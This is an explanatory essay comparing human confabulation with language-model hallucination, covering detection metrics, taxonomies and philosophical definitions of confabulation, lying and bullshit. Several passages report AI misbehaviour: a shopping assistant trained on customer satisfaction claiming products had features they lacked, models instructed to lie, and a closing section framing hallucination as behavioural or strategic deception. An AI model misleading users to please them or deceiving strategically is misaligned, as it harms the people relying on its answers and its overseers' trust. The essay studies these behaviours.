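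Another approach, introduced in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), trains a model to report afterwards when it has broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a version of GPT-5 trained this way hallucinated and reported it in 39.2% of tests, and hallucinated without reporting it in only 2.9%. In 11% of tests, it reported a hallucination it had not produced. Henry, by contrast, could not admit his error even with the evidence against his claim in front of him. But the method can't reveal an error that the model has no way of recognizing.

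Triviño and colleagues' treatment worked by making patients less sure of what they remembered. A model that drops correct answers needs instead to keep them when an objection contains no new evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training a model to resist pressure can also make it worse at accepting justified corrections.

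## Tests that apply clinical categories to language models

Clinicians sort confabulations into types because a patient who acts on a false memory may need different care from one who only adds wrong words to a list. Several researchers have similarly sorted the errors of language models, partly to learn which errors developers can detect or correct. They had to turn clinical descriptions into quantities a computer can calculate, and they chose very different quantities.

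### Kopelman's types as measurements

*The Character of Confabulation*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, starts from Kopelman's 1987 study of patients with Korsakoff syndrome and Alzheimer's disease. It describes spontaneous confabulation as confident, elaborate and coherent, and provoked confabulation as a briefer wrong answer to a direct question. It then measures three features of a model's answers:

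- Token entropy stands for confident delivery. It is low when the model gives one next token nearly all the probability, and high when many tokens are about equally likely.
- An elaboration ratio stands for the amount of narrative built around the answer.
- The gap between the model's reported and actual confidence stands for failed self-monitoring.

The study used 200 answers to trivia questions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with only 1.5 billion parameters. With reasoning on, the model attempted every question, got 17% right and confabulated on 66%, which the study divides into 29% spontaneous and 37% provoked. With reasoning off, it refused to answer 69% of the questions and got 3% right.

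An accuracy score would show only the improvement from 3% to 17% when reasoning was turned on. But with reasoning off, at most 28% of the answers could have been false, so the confabulation rate was at least 38 percentage points higher with reasoning on.

The split between spontaneous and provoked confabulation is less reliable. If each setting supplied half of the 200 answers, a difference between 29% and 37% could easily be due to chance, although the change in refusals could not. The automatic labels also contain errors. When compared with hand labels for 50 examples, they had a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce 30% agreement, the labels matched on about 80% of the examples.

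The names of the two types are also doubtful. Kopelman chose "provoked" and "spontaneous" to describe what triggers a confabulation, and a trivia question triggered every answer here. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* notes that clinicians learn about spontaneous confabulations mainly from a patient's history, whereas they can measure provoked ones with a set of questions. By that standard, all of the model's confabulations were provoked, and the study's two types separate the elaborate ones from the brief ones.

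Reasoning doesn't have this effect on every model. *TRAPSBench* (2026) asked models both answerable and unanswerable questions about videos. Reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash better at abstaining, by 4 to 13 percentage points depending on the dataset, but a reasoning version of Qwen still confabulated despite expressing doubt. The paper concludes that the effect depends on how developers trained the reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's refusals may also be partly due to an unusual setting, since its developers trained it to reason before answering.

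#### Whether entropy can stand for conviction

Low entropy shows that the next word was easy to predict, which is different from a speaker being convinced. Kazei measured a closely related quantity in Qwen3-1.7B, the average probability of the tokens the model produced. It was about 0.90 for correct answers and 0.86 for incorrect ones, but the two ranges overlapped heavily, and the highest-scoring wrong answers reached about 0.95. Refusals also scored highly because stock phrases like "I don't know" are very predictable, so the score can't be a measure of conviction about the answer.

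The reasoning models in *TRAPSBench* sometimes expressed a doubt in their written reasoning but left it out of the final answer. This happened in 24% of the Qwen model's confabulations. An entropy score for the final answer alone could miss that doubt.

The model's reported confidence may not help much either. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Hazel Kim and colleagues asked models for a confidence score with each answer. The scores were consistently high for wrong answers and almost always near zero when the model declined to answer, so they added little to what the wording of the response already showed.

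None of the three measurements captures anything like a patient's costly actions, such as walking out of therapy.

### Answers that change from one attempt to the next

Token entropy also mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about facts. A model might put nearly all its probability on Paris as the capital of France but still divide it between "Paris" and "It's Paris". *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a measure called semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of answers. Three of the same researchers had introduced the measure in 2023.

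Farquhar and colleagues define confabulations as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes answers KRAS G12D, a different mutation of the same protein. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently, such as common misconceptions learned from its training text, because they think these have a different cause.

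To calculate semantic entropy, a program asks the model the same question several times, usually ten. A second model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each logically implies the other. If P(c) is the probability of an answer with meaning c, then

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where the sum covers all the groups. The full method estimates P(c) from the probabilities the model gave to each answer, but a simpler version just counts answers and works about as well.

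If six of ten answers about sotorasib mean G12C and four mean G12D, the semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. The entropy would be zero if all ten answers had the same meaning, even if they were phrased differently, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten had different meanings. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Kalai would give ln 3, or about 1.10, the highest possible value for three answers.

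The researchers tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. When one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, semantic entropy was higher for the incorrect one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for ordinary entropy. The method sometimes fails because it groups answers incorrectly. For example, when a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the program treated the dates as conflicting.

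A more serious weakness is that a consistently wrong answer has a semantic entropy of zero. *Semantic Energy* (2025) found that in some datasets, when a model's answers all had the same meaning, they were wrong nearly half the time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Semantic entropy ranked the incorrect answer as more uncertain only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Farquhar and colleagues had said that their method does not address such errors, so these results show how much the definition leaves out but don't refute the method.

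### Answers that no rephrasing corrects

Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" almost in reverse, for wrong answers that persist. They ask each question in many ways, varying the wording, the instructions and the amount of randomness, without adding any hints. If the model fails to answer the original question correctly, the question gets one of three labels:

- Confabulation: every version produces a wrong answer with no expression of uncertainty. In symbols, ∀c: ¬correct(c) ∧ ¬uncertain(c), where c is any version, including the original.
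- Semantic illusion: at least one version produces the correct answer (∃c: correct(c)).
- Expressed uncertainty: no version produces the correct answer, but at least one produces an admission of doubt (∀c: ¬correct(c), and ∃c: uncertain(c)).

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark readily answer "two", although they know it was Noah's ark. Kim and colleagues count only confabulations and semantic illusions as hallucinations, because an answer that admits doubt warns the reader.

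The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on short factual questions, with 30 paraphrases of each. One set of instructions asked only for an answer. A larger set also invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. They then applied 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The table shows how the errors divided and the average results for the methods that rely on uncertainty estimates.

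| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions, no invitation | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of questions, with invitation | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Missed by detectors, no invitation | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Missed by detectors, with invitation | 50% | 36% | 31% |
| Detected errors corrected, no invitation | 4% | 30% | 0% |
| Detected errors corrected, with invitation | 2% | 30% | 0.4% |

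These methods corrected almost no confabulations, while methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20%. Among the detectors based on uncertainty, those that used the model's internal activity were best at finding confabulations, and those that relied on its wording were worst. But individual methods varied widely around these averages, and the study covers only two fairly small models.

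The difference in correction rates is partly expected because a semantic illusion is by definition a question the model can sometimes answer. Kim and colleagues reply that the correction methods received only the original question, and that the difference also appears with methods that don't use paraphrasing. This shows that their labels are useful for prediction, but not that the two kinds of error have different mechanisms.

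A single "I don't know" in any version is enough to change the label, so the fall in confabulations from 36% to 4% does not mean that the models usually abstained when invited to. The 2% figure is also not a fair counterpart to the patients' behaviour. Schnider's patients, who mostly said they did not know who Princess Lolita was, had been told only to answer as well as they could, while the models were told to give a short answer and nothing else, which discourages admissions of ignorance.

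#### Lucky guesses and missing knowledge

Kim and colleagues treat a correct answer to any version as evidence that the model can access the fact. For a typical semantic illusion, though, only 13% to 17% of the versions produced the correct answer, and some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. Thirty paraphrases, three instructions and five randomness settings make 450 versions. A model that guessed Kalai's birthday independently each time would be right at least once in about 71% of such tests, and its ignorance would then count as a semantic illusion. With ten versions, the chance is below 3%. Kim and colleagues found that labels become stable at about ten paraphrases and recommend using that many with little or no randomness, which also reduces the risk of lucky guesses.

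The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model may have stored a fact that no paraphrase brings out. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gave models the first token of the correct answer, which raised accuracy on trivia questions from 74.4% to 86.5% for Gemma 3 12B and from 77.0% to 89.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, the two models Kim and colleagues tested. Some of the gain must come from the hint, since a first token rules out most wrong answers. But the improvement also suggests that "confabulation" in this sense covers both missing facts and stored facts that the model needs help to retrieve. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe their confabulation rate as an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge.

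### One question under two definitions

The sotorasib question shows how the definitions conflict. Suppose a model first answers incorrectly and never expresses doubt, and the table shows all its responses in ten further attempts.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Label from Farquhar and colleagues | Label from Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| G12D every time | 0 | Consistent error, not a confabulation | Confabulation |
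| G12D four times, G12C (correct) six times | 0.67 | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Ten different wrong targets | 2.30 | Confabulation | Confabulation |

The two definitions agree only when the model's answers vary and are never right. A developer who read that a product had "eliminated confabulation" would need to know which definition the seller used. Yarin Gal of the University of Oxford is an author of both papers, so the definitions don't come from entirely separate research groups.

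Other researchers use "confabulation" differently. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, apply it to made-up facts about things unknown to the model. *TRAPSBench* applies it to any failure to abstain from an unanswerable question. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, from April 2026, stays close to the 2024 definition and applies it to answers that lack supporting knowledge and are arbitrary or mutually inconsistent.

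The meaning of "hallucination" is hardly more settled. Kim and colleagues found that only 35% of 91 papers with that word in the title defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

Persistence is the better match for some patients. Henry kept saying he had been married for four months through several rounds of questioning. However, Kim and colleagues choose the term because they associate confabulation with absent or inaccessible memories, but many confabulations come from real memories that belong to another time. Their definition also includes misconceptions that a model learned from false text. Farquhar and colleagues have good reason to exclude such cases, because a person who repeats a myth from a schoolbook is misinformed, not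 confabulating.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, classify errors separately by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and by how certain it is, without using the clinical term. They first look for facts that a model gives correctly every time it is asked directly, then test whether other prompts with the same meaning lead it to answer incorrectly. In 9% to 43% of cases, depending on the conditions, the model was wrong with high certainty despite having the knowledge.

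To check that the knowledge was there, the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity, which reduced errors by up to 22% when the model had the knowledge and by less than 8% when it did not. These results show that it is risky to infer certainty from knowledge or knowledge from certainty, which people are more likely to do when they use a single category such as "confabulation".

### Comparing false text from people and models

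The studies above use clinical or technical rules to classify what models write. Another approach is to compare it with false text written by people. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, describes 212 pairs of true and false answers in nine subjects, including medicine, finance and programming. Marín took the true answers from authoritative sources. A person with no expertise wrote the false ones from memory, and Marín kept the two answers in each pair within 20% of each other in length.

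Some of the false answers are elaborate. One says that the gene-editing tool CRISPR works by correcting protein folding, when it actually cuts DNA. Another describes a nonexistent flat 15% tax on withdrawals from an American retirement account.

Marín used the collection to check whether detectors work as well as standard tests suggest. Many test sets contain falsehoods that a model was told to write, and a detector might be picking up traces of that instruction. A simple detector converts each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and labels the answer closer to the question as true. It was right for 88% to 97% of pairs from HaluEval, a test set of this kind, but for only 69% to 78% of the pairs with human-written falsehoods.

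Traces of the instruction can't explain all of this gap, because Marín also told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write plausible falsehoods for the same 212 questions, and these were harder to detect than HaluEval's. The detector's success rate on them was 73% to 76%, about the same as for the human-written ones. How closely a false answer resembles the true one seems to matter more, and HaluEval's false answers are often very different from the true ones.

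Marín's description of the human answers as provoked confabulations is doubtful. A healthy person wrote them without knowing the correct answers, and may have been well aware of guessing. A confabulating patient who says he had dinner at home last night believes he is remembering it. The collection is therefore better evidence about human guessing than about confabulation, and it covers only one person's guesses.

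#### Falsehoods as stories

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) tested whether false statements read more like stories than true ones do. In *Confabulation: The Surprising Value of Large Language Model Hallucinations*, they argue that people make up plausible details to turn incomplete information into a coherent story, and that models do something similar. They trained a program to estimate the probability that a text is a story, then applied it to three sets of dialogue.

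| Dialogue set | Who wrote the hallucinated replies | Story score, hallucinated | Story score, truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

Hallucinated replies scored higher in all three sets. But people wrote the FaithDial replies, so the 0.10 difference there isn't direct evidence about language models. In HaluEval, the only set in which a chatbot wrote all the hallucinated replies, the difference was 0.017, about a tenth of the typical spread in scores. ChatGPT also wrote those falsehoods on request, so they are poor examples of errors that arise in ordinary use.

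Sui and colleagues also found that more story-like replies tended to be more coherent, which they take as a sign that the tendency to confabulate is useful. The relationship was statistically significant but accounted for almost none of the variation in coherence (a pseudo-R² of 0.004). The study gives some reason to think that unsupported statements in conversation tend to be story-like, whether people or models make them, but little reason to think that models have an impulse to tell stories.

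### A proposal for a fairer test

None of these studies gives patients and models the same test. The Confabulation Battery would be a good starting point for a shared test, because patient results already exist and it counts "I don't know" separately from wrong answers. The following design is a proposal that no one has carried out.

Questions about word meanings, news, history and the future of the world could stay largely as they are. Questions about the patient's own life need a substitute, because a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. Researchers could have an agent that keeps notes work in a simulated office for several weeks, and record everything it does. They could then ask it where it is working, what it did last Tuesday and what it will do tomorrow, and check its answers against the recordings, as relatives confirm a patient's answers.

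The agent's work should include routines with occasional exceptions. It might send a sales report every morning except one, when the system was down. If it later said it had sent the report that day, the error would resemble the habit confabulations that Dalla Barba and colleagues found most often in patients.

Some "don't know" questions written for people may not work for a model. Few people know what Marilyn Monroe's father did for a living, but a model may have read it. The researchers would have to replace such questions with ones about facts that no available text records, such as what a private individual ate on a given day. For the agent's own past, they could ask about a date before its work began. Only some of the "don't know" questions should mention a date, since a model may have learned to decline questions of a recognizable type.

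Patients, healthy people and models should all receive the same neutral instruction to answer as well as they can. A second run could also invite them to say "I don't know", to measure how much the invitation changes each group's behaviour. Raters would score every answer by the battery's existing rules, without knowing its source.

Dalla Barba and colleagues retested their patients after about a year, but a delay alone doesn't change a model whose parameters are fixed. A retest could instead use a fresh conversation, then another after the agent has condensed its notes, and finally a newer version of the model. The patients confabulated again on nearly half of the questions they had confabulated on before, although confabulations made up only about 18% of all their answers in the second session. Researchers should likewise compare how often a model repeats its errors with its overall error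 rate, and record whether the repeated errors have identical content.

One model answering 165 questions would be a single case, even if researchers repeated the questions many times. The patient study tested thirteen patients and thirteen healthy people, so a comparable study would need about thirteen models, preferably from several developers. If models resemble most confabulating patients, they should confabulate most often about specific events in their own past and do relatively well on the "don't know" questions. If they also do badly on those questions, they would be closer to LM, who said he had spent 13 March 1985 in the Senart Forest.

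The questions would still elicit only provoked confabulations. To find spontaneous ones, the researchers would have to search the recordings of the agent's work for false claims that nobody had asked for, and check whether the agent acted on them.

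## Whether unfounded but sincere assertion is a category that fits models

Even if a model answered the Confabulation Battery exactly as patients do, its score would not show whether its false answers were sincere. The same false sentence can be a lie, an honest mistake, bullshit or a confabulation, depending on what the speaker believes, intends and can find out. Suppose four people each tell a colleague that Kalai's birthday is 3 July, when it is in the autumn.

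| Speaker | Belief | Intention | Could the speaker discover the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | Knows the date is wrong | To make the colleague believe it | Already knows |
| Person who misread a calendar | Believes the date | To inform | Yes, by looking again |
| Bullshitter | Doesn't care whether the date is right | To seem like a close friend of Kalai's | Yes, but has no interest in doing so |
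| Confabulator | Believes the date | To inform | Not easily, because nothing feels wrong |

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt uses "bullshit" to mean speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. In a passage reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he explains that a bullshitter deceives people about what he is up to, though he may not deceive them about the facts or even about what he takes the facts to be. In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who visits a town and says that its people make it wonderful. The remark may well be true, but the politician neither knows nor cares whether it is.

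A language model doesn't clearly belong in any of the four rows, because they all describe speakers with beliefs and intentions. Philosophers' attempts to define confabulation precisely help show which parts of the description a model could satisfy.

### Six conditions for confabulating

Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, discusses a definition that the philosopher William Hirstein published in 2005. According to Hirstein, a person confabulates if and only if she meets six conditions:

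1. She claims something.
2. She believes it.
3. Her thought is ill-grounded.
4. She does not know that it is ill-grounded.
5. She should know that it is ill-grounded.
6. She is confident about it.

The table applies the conditions to C's claim that he had been in hospital for two days, and to DeepSeek-V3's answer that Kalai's birthday is 3 July.

| Condition | C | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a claim | Yes | Only in a weak sense |
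| Believes it | Very probably | Doubtful |
| Ill-grounded | Yes | Yes |
| Does not know this | Yes | Yes, but almost anything without beliefs would pass |
| Should know this | Yes, since a healthy man would | Depends on whose standard applies |
| Is confident | Apparently | The wording is |

#### Whether a chatbot claims anything

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) gives several reasons to think a chatbot's sentences have no literal meaning. On some theories of language, words refer to things only if the speaker has the right causal or social relation to those things. On others, a sentence gets its meaning from what the speaker intends to communicate, or from a convention the speaker follows, and following a convention requires being able to do otherwise. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a speaker can assert something sincerely only if he could also choose to assert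 something insincerely.

Mallory concludes that people who talk to chatbots are playing a game of make-believe, in which the chatbot is a fictional character. They aren't necessarily deluded, and they can learn real facts this way, just as someone can learn where the town of Crotone is by pretending that Italy is a boot and being told that Crotone lies on its arch. On this view, a hallucinated birthday is a false claim by a fictional speaker, and there is no real speaker who could be sincere.

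Some evidence suggests that models can do something like speaking insincerely, as Williams requires. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie about the capital of Australia. While the model was still processing the formatting tokens before its reply, its middle layers were producing candidates such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne". When the researchers switched off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, which are small components that move information between tokens, its rate of false answers to simple questions fell to about what it is when the model isn't told to lie.

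Williams would probably not accept instructed lying as insincere assertion, because being told to lie isn't the same as deciding to lie. The experiment still suggests that instructed lying depends on parts of the network that ordinary errors don't need. This supports the common view that hallucination isn't lying, at least for this small model and these simple questions.

Fisher offers a way to discuss a chatbot's errors without settling whether it is a speaker. When a user asks for a fact, the chatbot's reply can be true or false and takes the place of a person's answer. Someone who relies on DeepSeek-V3's answer about Kalai's birthday will send him a card on the wrong day, whether or not the claim was fictional. This justifies treating the model's output as a claim for practical purposes, but not as an expression of belief.

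#### Whether it believes the claim

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) follows Hirstein in holding that confabulating patients believe their explanations and so aren't lying. It suggests that models may show a "structural analog" of confabulation, because they generate plausible explanations without access to the causes they describe. The analogy covers the missing access but not the belief, which was the reason for saying the patients weren't lying.

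*The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* includes a table of parallels that matches a confabulating patient's conviction with a model's fluent and confident output. But a model's refusals are as fluent as its errors, so fluency can't be treated as equivalent to belief in a particular answer.

A more useful proposal is to treat the probability a model gives a statement as its degree of belief. Even by this undemanding standard, DeepSeek-V3 probably did not believe that Kalai was born on 3 July. It gave three different dates in three independent attempts, which would happen at most about 10% of the time if it had given any one date a probability of 80%. A misconception that a model repeats however the question is worded is a better candidate for belief. Some hallucinations may therefore meet the belief condition while others from the same model do not.

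#### Whether it should know better

To exclude liars, Hirstein required that a confabulator not know her claim is unfounded. Bernecker objects that this condition is too weak, because someone who suspects on poor evidence that her claim is unfounded doesn't know that it is, and would still count as a confabulator. Bernecker instead requires that she not even believe it is unfounded. Both versions exclude human liars, but a pocket calculator meets both because it has no beliefs. Meeting the condition tells us something about C only because he can have beliefs about his own memory.

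The condition that the speaker should know better is more controversial. Hirstein means that if the speaker's brain were working properly, she would recognize the claim as ill-grounded and not make it. Bernecker replies that people can't be obliged to know what they have no way of finding out. The shoppers who chose identical stockings couldn't tell by introspection that position had affected their choice. In another experiment, Rahmanovic and colleagues hypnotized people into thinking that one of their arms belonged to someone else, and told them to forget the suggestion. When asked why they had picked up objects with the unaffected arm, the subjects said things like "my other arm is stuck". They had no way of knowing that this was unfounded either.

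Adding that the person should know "under normal conditions" would not help Hirstein's definition much, because people are also unaware of many of their ordinary biases. Requiring the conditions to be free of confabulation would exclude those biases, but it would make the definition circular.

DeepSeek-V3 has no earlier, healthy state to set the standard. "Should" can also refer to what something is for, as when we say a smoke alarm should have gone off. By that standard the model should have abstained, as its instructions required. But this standard comes from the people who build and use the model, so failing to meet it doesn't show that anything in the model has broken down.

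### When an ill-grounded answer is true

Hirstein's definition doesn't mention falsity, so a true statement can be a confabulation. Bernecker gives the example, from McKay and Kinsbourne, of a patient who has lost access to his biographical information but happens to give his correct age. A hypochondriac might likewise seem to remember having had thyroid cancer, with little or no evidence, when he did have it but nobody detected it.

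Bernecker thinks ill-groundedness is also the wrong test and proposes a causal one. A person remembers something only if her present state depends on how she represented it in the past. If she had represented it differently, she would now seem to remember something different. A confabulation lacks this dependence, so it can match the past only by luck.

A person can have an experience and later form a true belief about it without remembering it. For example, Jane is severely depressed, and her memory turns every friendly encounter into an unfriendly one. She meets Jennifer, who openly dislikes her, and later seems to remember that Jennifer disliked her. Her belief is true, and the meeting helped cause it. But she would have believed the same thing if Jennifer had been friendly, so she doesn't remember Jennifer's dislike.

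The causal theory's test works well for a model's lucky guess. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 had guessed Kalai's real birthday without having learned it. It would have been equally likely to give that date if Kalai had been born in March, so the answer would be a confabulation under the causal theory, even though a benchmark would mark it correct. By contrast, if Einstein had been born on another day, the training text would have contained that day, and the model would very probably give it.

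Engineers can test this dependence more directly than clinicians, who cannot change a patient's past. They could train two copies of a small model on texts that differ only in one person's birthday, then see whether the copies give different answers. Bernecker accepts that experiments of this general kind, in which changing one thing changes another, can provide evidence of such dependence.

The theory has trouble with some of the most typical patients, though. C said that he had recently married a local girl in Lancaster, which had once been true. If he had married someone else, he would presumably have said something else, so his statement depends on a past experience. To count it as a confabulation, Bernecker would have to say that it depends on the wrong experience, since C was talking about recent events. He would then need a way to decide which event a false memory is about.

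When a model repeats a myth from its training text, its answer depends on that text, so under the causal theory it would not be a confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues likewise exclude misconceptions that a model has learned.

Bernecker's case against ill-groundedness is less convincing than the causal test. One argument is that a confabulation can be justified if justification only requires beliefs to fit together, as Henry's story about adoption fitted with his four-month marriage. But Hirstein requires a reliable process, and Bernecker concedes that confabulations would very rarely meet that requirement. When a model gives a stranger's birthday, tests of reliability and causal dependence produce the same result. Neither test requires the model to experience remembering, although Bernecker developed the theory for people who do.

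### Whether the metaphor fails

Pantsar and Fabry argue that describing chatbot mistakes as confabulation obscures them. They rely on Lakoff and Johnson's theory of metaphor, in which a metaphor uses something familiar to explain something less familiar. The metaphor fails if the familiar thing is itself unclear, if the two things are too dissimilar, or if there is no workable way to match their parts.

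One objection to the term "confabulation" is that its meaning is unclear, because researchers apply it to amnesia, denial of blindness, young children's stories and the reasons healthy people give for their choices. Computer scientists have since adopted conflicting technical definitions, which supports the objection. Writers therefore have good reason to state which definition they are using, but the term can still be useful once they do.

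Pantsar and Fabry consider one such restriction, to false memories, and reject it because chatbots have no personal past to remember. This reason is not decisive, because not all confabulation concerns the past. Patients also give false answers about general knowledge, though less often than about their own lives, and people with Anton syndrome confabulate about what is in front of them. A definition based on ill-groundedness covers these cases and requires no shared mechanism. The argument about personal history also applies less clearly to agents that keep notes on their work than to the chatbots of 2024, though such notes may not be the kind of memory Pantsar and Fabry mean.

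Their remaining argument is that people confabulate partly in an unconscious attempt to make sense of themselves and their experiences, and that there is no evidence that chatbots do anything similar. They cite Bortolotti, among others, for the claim about people, but Bortolotti's own definition of confabulation doesn't include this purpose.

#### What confabulation costs and what it is good for

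In Bortolotti's account, a person explaining an everyday choice confabulates only if she doesn't know some of its main causes and makes an ill-grounded claim about them. Often, but not always, she also takes on further unfounded beliefs. For example, a company director who unknowingly rejected a candidate, Arya, because of bias may explain that the successful candidate, Tim, had more experience. She now has a false belief about the two CVs as well as about herself. But a shopper who says she chose a nightgown because it was softer may be right that it was softer and wrong only about why she chose it.

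Bortolotti argues that confabulation has benefits too. Laura, a hospital patient with dementia, says she spent the morning working at the office. The claim is false, but it preserves something true about her earlier life and supports her sense of being competent. It also keeps her talking to other people, who may correct her. When healthy people give a reason, they can start a conversation in which someone questions it, whereas saying "I don't know" may suggest that they had no reason, which leaves nothing to discuss.

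These benefits are effects of confabulating, and the person does not confabulate in order to get them. A model could therefore meet Bortolotti's two conditions without gaining anything from its false statements. Pantsar and Fabry are right about the difference in purpose, but that difference doesn't rule out the comparison.

The difference does matter for how much confabulation people should tolerate. A nurse might reasonably leave Laura's story about the office uncorrected. There is no comparable reason to leave a chatbot's wrong answer about a birthday uncorrected, since no good evidence shows that a chatbot has a sense of competence to protect, and the user has to deal with the consequences of the error. A correction may improve the rest of the conversation, but it doesn't by itself change the model's parameters.

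Pantsar and Fabry would prefer plain words such as "inaccurate" or "wrong". Those words don't distinguish a made-up birthday from a myth the model learned from its training text, and they don't apply to a lucky guess. "Ill-grounded" applies to the made-up birthday and the lucky guess but not to the learned myth. It describes how the answer came about without implying that the model has a mind, so it keeps most of what is useful in "confabulation" and avoids most of Pantsar and Fabry's objections.

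### Indifference to truth

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. They reason that a language model generates likely text, which is often true, but has no concern for whether it is true. They distinguish hard bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is trying to do, from soft bullshit, which does not. They hold that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

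Pantsar and Fabry reply that this is one more metaphor from human psychology. Even soft bullshit, as Hicks and colleagues define it, presupposes a speaker with an agenda. Hicks and colleagues also suggest that ChatGPT might produce hard bullshit. They base this partly on what its developers designed it to do and partly on the fact that people can describe it as having intentions, which doesn't show that it has any.

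Fisher raises a related problem. Hicks and colleagues count a speaker as indifferent to the truth if it has no attitude towards it. But wind has no attitude towards the truth either, and it does not bullshit when it makes a sound like "shhh" in the trees. Fisher therefore replaces indifference with a condition on how an answer is produced, so that a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true.

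By this definition, a model can bullshit but doesn't have to. In October 2023, ChatGPT told Fisher a detailed story about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. Given the same prompt in November, it replied that there was no record of this. Fisher suspects that the program had begun to check its possible answers, though a change in training could have produced the same result without any check.

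This definition of bullshit may be too broad. Most people who say that Paris is the capital of France don't first check whether the answer is true, but rely on a memory that is dependable for such facts. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal pathway doesn't examine a finished answer either, so even the model's correct replies could count as bullshit. When a model gives a false birthday for a stranger, the fault is that the process behind the answer is unreliable, and a person can have an unreliable memory while caring a great deal about the truth.

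#### Measuring indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned Frankfurt's idea into a number. They compare the probability a model privately gives a statement, p, with whether it claims that the statement is true (y = 1) or false (y = 0). The Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between the two. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true and the others false, r is about 0.99 and the index is about 0.01. If it claims instead that the statements at 0.9 and 0.1 are true, r is zero and the index is 1, because its claims no longer depend on its probabilities. A model that systematically claimed the opposite of what it found probable would also score near zero. The sign of r would identify it as a liar, which fits Frankfurt's view that liars, unlike bullshitters,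 keep track of the truth.

The researchers used the index to study shopping assistants built on two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. A customer wanted a product with a particular feature. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that the product lacked it, or did not show either way. The table gives the share of cases in which Llama-3-8b told the customer that the product had the feature, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback aimed at immediate customer satisfaction.

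| Information available to the assistant | Claimed the feature, before training | Claimed the feature, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The training also raised the Bullshit Index by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts, rather than much more confused about them. More than 80% of its answers now received the highest satisfaction rating, so a developer who looked only at ratings would have seen an improvement.

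These were small models, and the training rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction, so the figures don't show what current training methods do. The "private" probability also came from the model's answers to multiple-choice questions, so it is a second answer in a different format and may not be a belief. Still, the model answered one way in a quiz and another way to a customer, while a patient like C would probably give the same answer in both settings.

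Liang and colleagues divide hallucinations into honest mistakes, where the claim follows the model's inaccurate internal estimate, and bullshit, where the model makes the claim regardless of that estimate. If they are right, neither "bullshit" nor "confabulation" describes all hallucinations.

#### Indifference in the reward

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) places the indifference to truth in the training rather than in the model. People who rate answers tend to prefer confident, complete ones, so training rewards the appearance of knowledge. DeVilling calls the result bullshit without a bullshitter. This account avoids having to attribute an attitude to a program.

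DeVilling goes too far in claiming that the reward is indifferent to truth. Raters sometimes notice errors, and several kinds of post-training are known to reduce hallucinations. The benchmarks that encourage guessing also reward truth, because a guess earns a point only if it is right. A student who guesses on a multiple-choice exam faces the same scoring and wants to be right, unlike Frankfurt's bullshitter.

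### Deception without intent

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, class hallucination as a form of deception. They follow Park and colleagues in defining deception as producing outputs that systematically cause or maintain false beliefs. They call deception behavioural if it is a side effect of training, and strategic if the model selects the misleading output because it serves a goal.

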